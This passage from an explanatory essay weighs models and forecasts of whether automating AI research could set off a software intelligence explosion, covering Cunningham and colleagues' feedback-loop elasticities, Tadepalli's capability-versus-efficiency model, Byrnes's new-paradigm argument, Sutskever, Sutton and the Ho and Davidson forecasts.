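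The result also depends on how the costs are split at the start. If the process that AI labour can improve takes 90 of the 100 units, a tenfold gain in that process makes the whole 5.3 times as efficient, and the limit is 10 instead of 2. To predict the effect on AI as a whole, we would need to know what share of the cost of a better model comes from work that AI labour can speed up, and companies don't publish this.

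### Growth spurts and the strength of the feedback loop

When a model needs both processes, progress can accelerate for a while and then slow down. At first, a 1% gain in the second process raises overall efficiency by about 0.5%. After a tenfold gain, the second process accounts for only 5 of the 55 remaining units, and another 1% gain adds only 0.09%. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". It ends unless AI systems also start to improve the first process. It can also end because a method nears a natural limit, as when training code approaches the chips' top speed.

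To see whether AI progress could keep accelerating, they multiply three quantities:

return to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of efficiency

Each is an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. If their product is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one, so the acceleration sustains itself.

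Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Models gain about 6.5 points on the index each time training compute grows by a factor of 2.7, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. The product therefore passes 1 if a one-point gain raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

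They estimate that the actual figure is 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

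Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% per point. Making people faster at their own tasks also raises research output by a smaller factor, because research needs compute as well as labour. But an average over more than a year hides recent changes, and each new model now seems to add more to research than earlier ones did.

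The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Ho estimates, rather than threefold, and everything else stays the same, the return to research rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. The calibration helps show what companies should measure, but we can't use it to judge with any confidence whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself.

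Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not extend to AI as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The acceleration requires only the narrow ones. An AI system could therefore become extremely good at optimising training code while its progress in other areas, such as hospital or factory work, was limited by a lack of better data. The gains might still spread if a narrow system discovered, for example, how to make models learn from far fewer examples.

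### More capable AI researchers and cheaper ones

Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, replaces this single measure of capability with two. In Tadepalli's model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much of that work it does per unit of compute. With chips and human researchers fixed, an intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough, and fast progress in one can't make up for slow progress in the other.

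If AI could do 90% of research tasks and its labour were unlimited, research would still go at most about 370 times as fast as with people alone, because people would have to do the other 10%. If AI labour were equal to nine times the human labour, research could go at most ten times as fast, however many tasks AI could do. A company therefore needs both more capable AI researchers and a way to run many more of them on the same chips.

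Tadepalli estimates separate returns for capability and efficiency, with 1 as the threshold. The estimate for capability is 3.45, based on METR's measurements of how long a task AI systems can complete. The estimate for efficiency is only 1.07, because the compute needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen about 2.5-fold a year while research staff have grown about 2.4-fold. In 200,000 random draws from the plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of cases, and efficiency had the lower return in 80%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion.

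If efficiency is the tighter limit, some cheap research matters more than it first appears. Engineers can often make finished models cheaper to run without training a new one, which would directly increase the supply of AI labour. Measuring efficiency progress better also becomes more urgent, since learning its true rate would remove 45% of the model's uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all its other inputs together.

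The capability estimate probably overstates what AI can do in research. It assumes that a task's length determines whether AI can do it, and METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring. The agents that tried to write NeurIPS papers failed because of poor judgement, not because the work took too long.

The model also leaves out experiment compute, which is a more serious problem for the argument about cheap areas. When Tadepalli includes it, research inputs grow faster and the return on efficiency falls to 0.8, below the threshold. The efficiency rate is an average of four estimates that differ more than tenfold. The lowest counts only pretraining gains that did not depend on scale, and using it alone would put the return at about 0.1. That estimate is not a fair measure of how fast models become cheaper to run, but it shows how much the return may depend on whether past gains would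 have happened without growing compute.

### A new paradigm from small machines

All these estimates extrapolate from today's methods. A cheap discovery would matter much more if it replaced them.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) expects fast progress in research that doesn't need large training runs to speed up AI as a whole. Byrnes thinks that language models will never match people at long, ambitious projects such as building a company from nothing, but that a very different learning algorithm will. The evidence is that the human brain's design has to fit into a fairly small genome, yet people with essentially the same brains as their ancestors on the savannah invented farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes guesses that one gaming chip could train a human-level system from scratch, and that perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research would separate the first impressive results from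 superintelligence. If so, the most important research is already being done on toy models.

The brain proves that a much better learner is possible, but not that people can find one soon or run it on one chip. A reader replying to *Foom & Doom 1* put the computation in a human lifetime at roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which cost about $200,000 at the time. The reader argued that experiments of this size had recently become affordable, which is a reason to expect new paradigms sooner. An H100 at top speed would need nearly ten years to do that much computation, so one gaming chip would be enough only if the brain needs far less than the reader estimated.

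Another reader noted that several rival architectures, including Mamba, match transformers without substantially beating them. This suggests that they share a limit and that most gains come from scale. Someone replied that the limit could come from the general approach all these architectures share, as Byrnes believes.

Byrnes supports only part of the argument that AI labour can speed up progress. Byrnes thinks language models might help to find the new algorithm, but expects them to be tools, much like the programming library PyTorch. To explain how a simple idea could stay hidden for decades, Byrnes pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that was then unsolved. Researchers proved it with AI in November 2026, which makes it harder to assume that AI systems will only assist. But a new learning algorithm, unlike a proof, needs a training run before anyone knows whether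 it works.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, makes a more moderate claim. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that ideas had become scarcer than compute. AlexNet was trained on two GPUs, and no experiment in the Transformer paper used more than 64. Sutskever therefore thought it "far from obvious" that research needs the largest computers, though more compute does help to build the best system. Like Byrnes, he thinks models lack something, because people learn from far fewer examples and generalise much better.

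Patel objected that the Transformer became important because others validated it at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how a company with 50 ideas would know which was the next Transformer. Sutskever answered that his company had raised $3 billion and, with no products to serve, could use much of it for research. That may well be enough to test a new idea convincingly, but $3 billion buys a great many chips, so his answer supports research below the frontier much better than research on a few machines.

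*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use more computation have outperformed other methods by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers who assume that the computation available to them will stay constant build their own knowledge into their systems. This brings a quick improvement, but methods that use more computation later overtake them.

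Sutton's argument is weaker if the number of chips is fixed, because he accepts that human knowledge would then be one of the only ways to improve performance. It has more force in the actual world, where compute is still growing quickly and a clever method for small machines may soon be obsolete. His argument also allows for discoveries that take little compute. But if the next paradigm follows the Transformer's pattern, its discoverers will still need large runs to get most of the benefit.

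### Ho's and Davidson's forecasts

Ho made two changes to earlier models of the software intelligence explosion. Raising the assumed rate of software progress above threefold a year made an explosion more likely, but accounting for how much of that progress came from growing training compute made it less likely. On balance, Ho thought an explosion less likely than before, and in February 2026 gave about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in one year. In spring 2025, Davidson, who is usually seen as being on the other side of this debate, had put the chance of the same amount of progress without new hardware at 10% to 40%.

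Five orders of magnitude is a 100,000-fold gain. At Ho's usual rate of tenfold a year, that would be five years of progress in one year, and at threefold a year it would be more than ten years' worth. A company could double or triple its pace by automating research and still fall well short of what either of them forecast. Ho expects that automation would definitely speed up AI progress to some extent.
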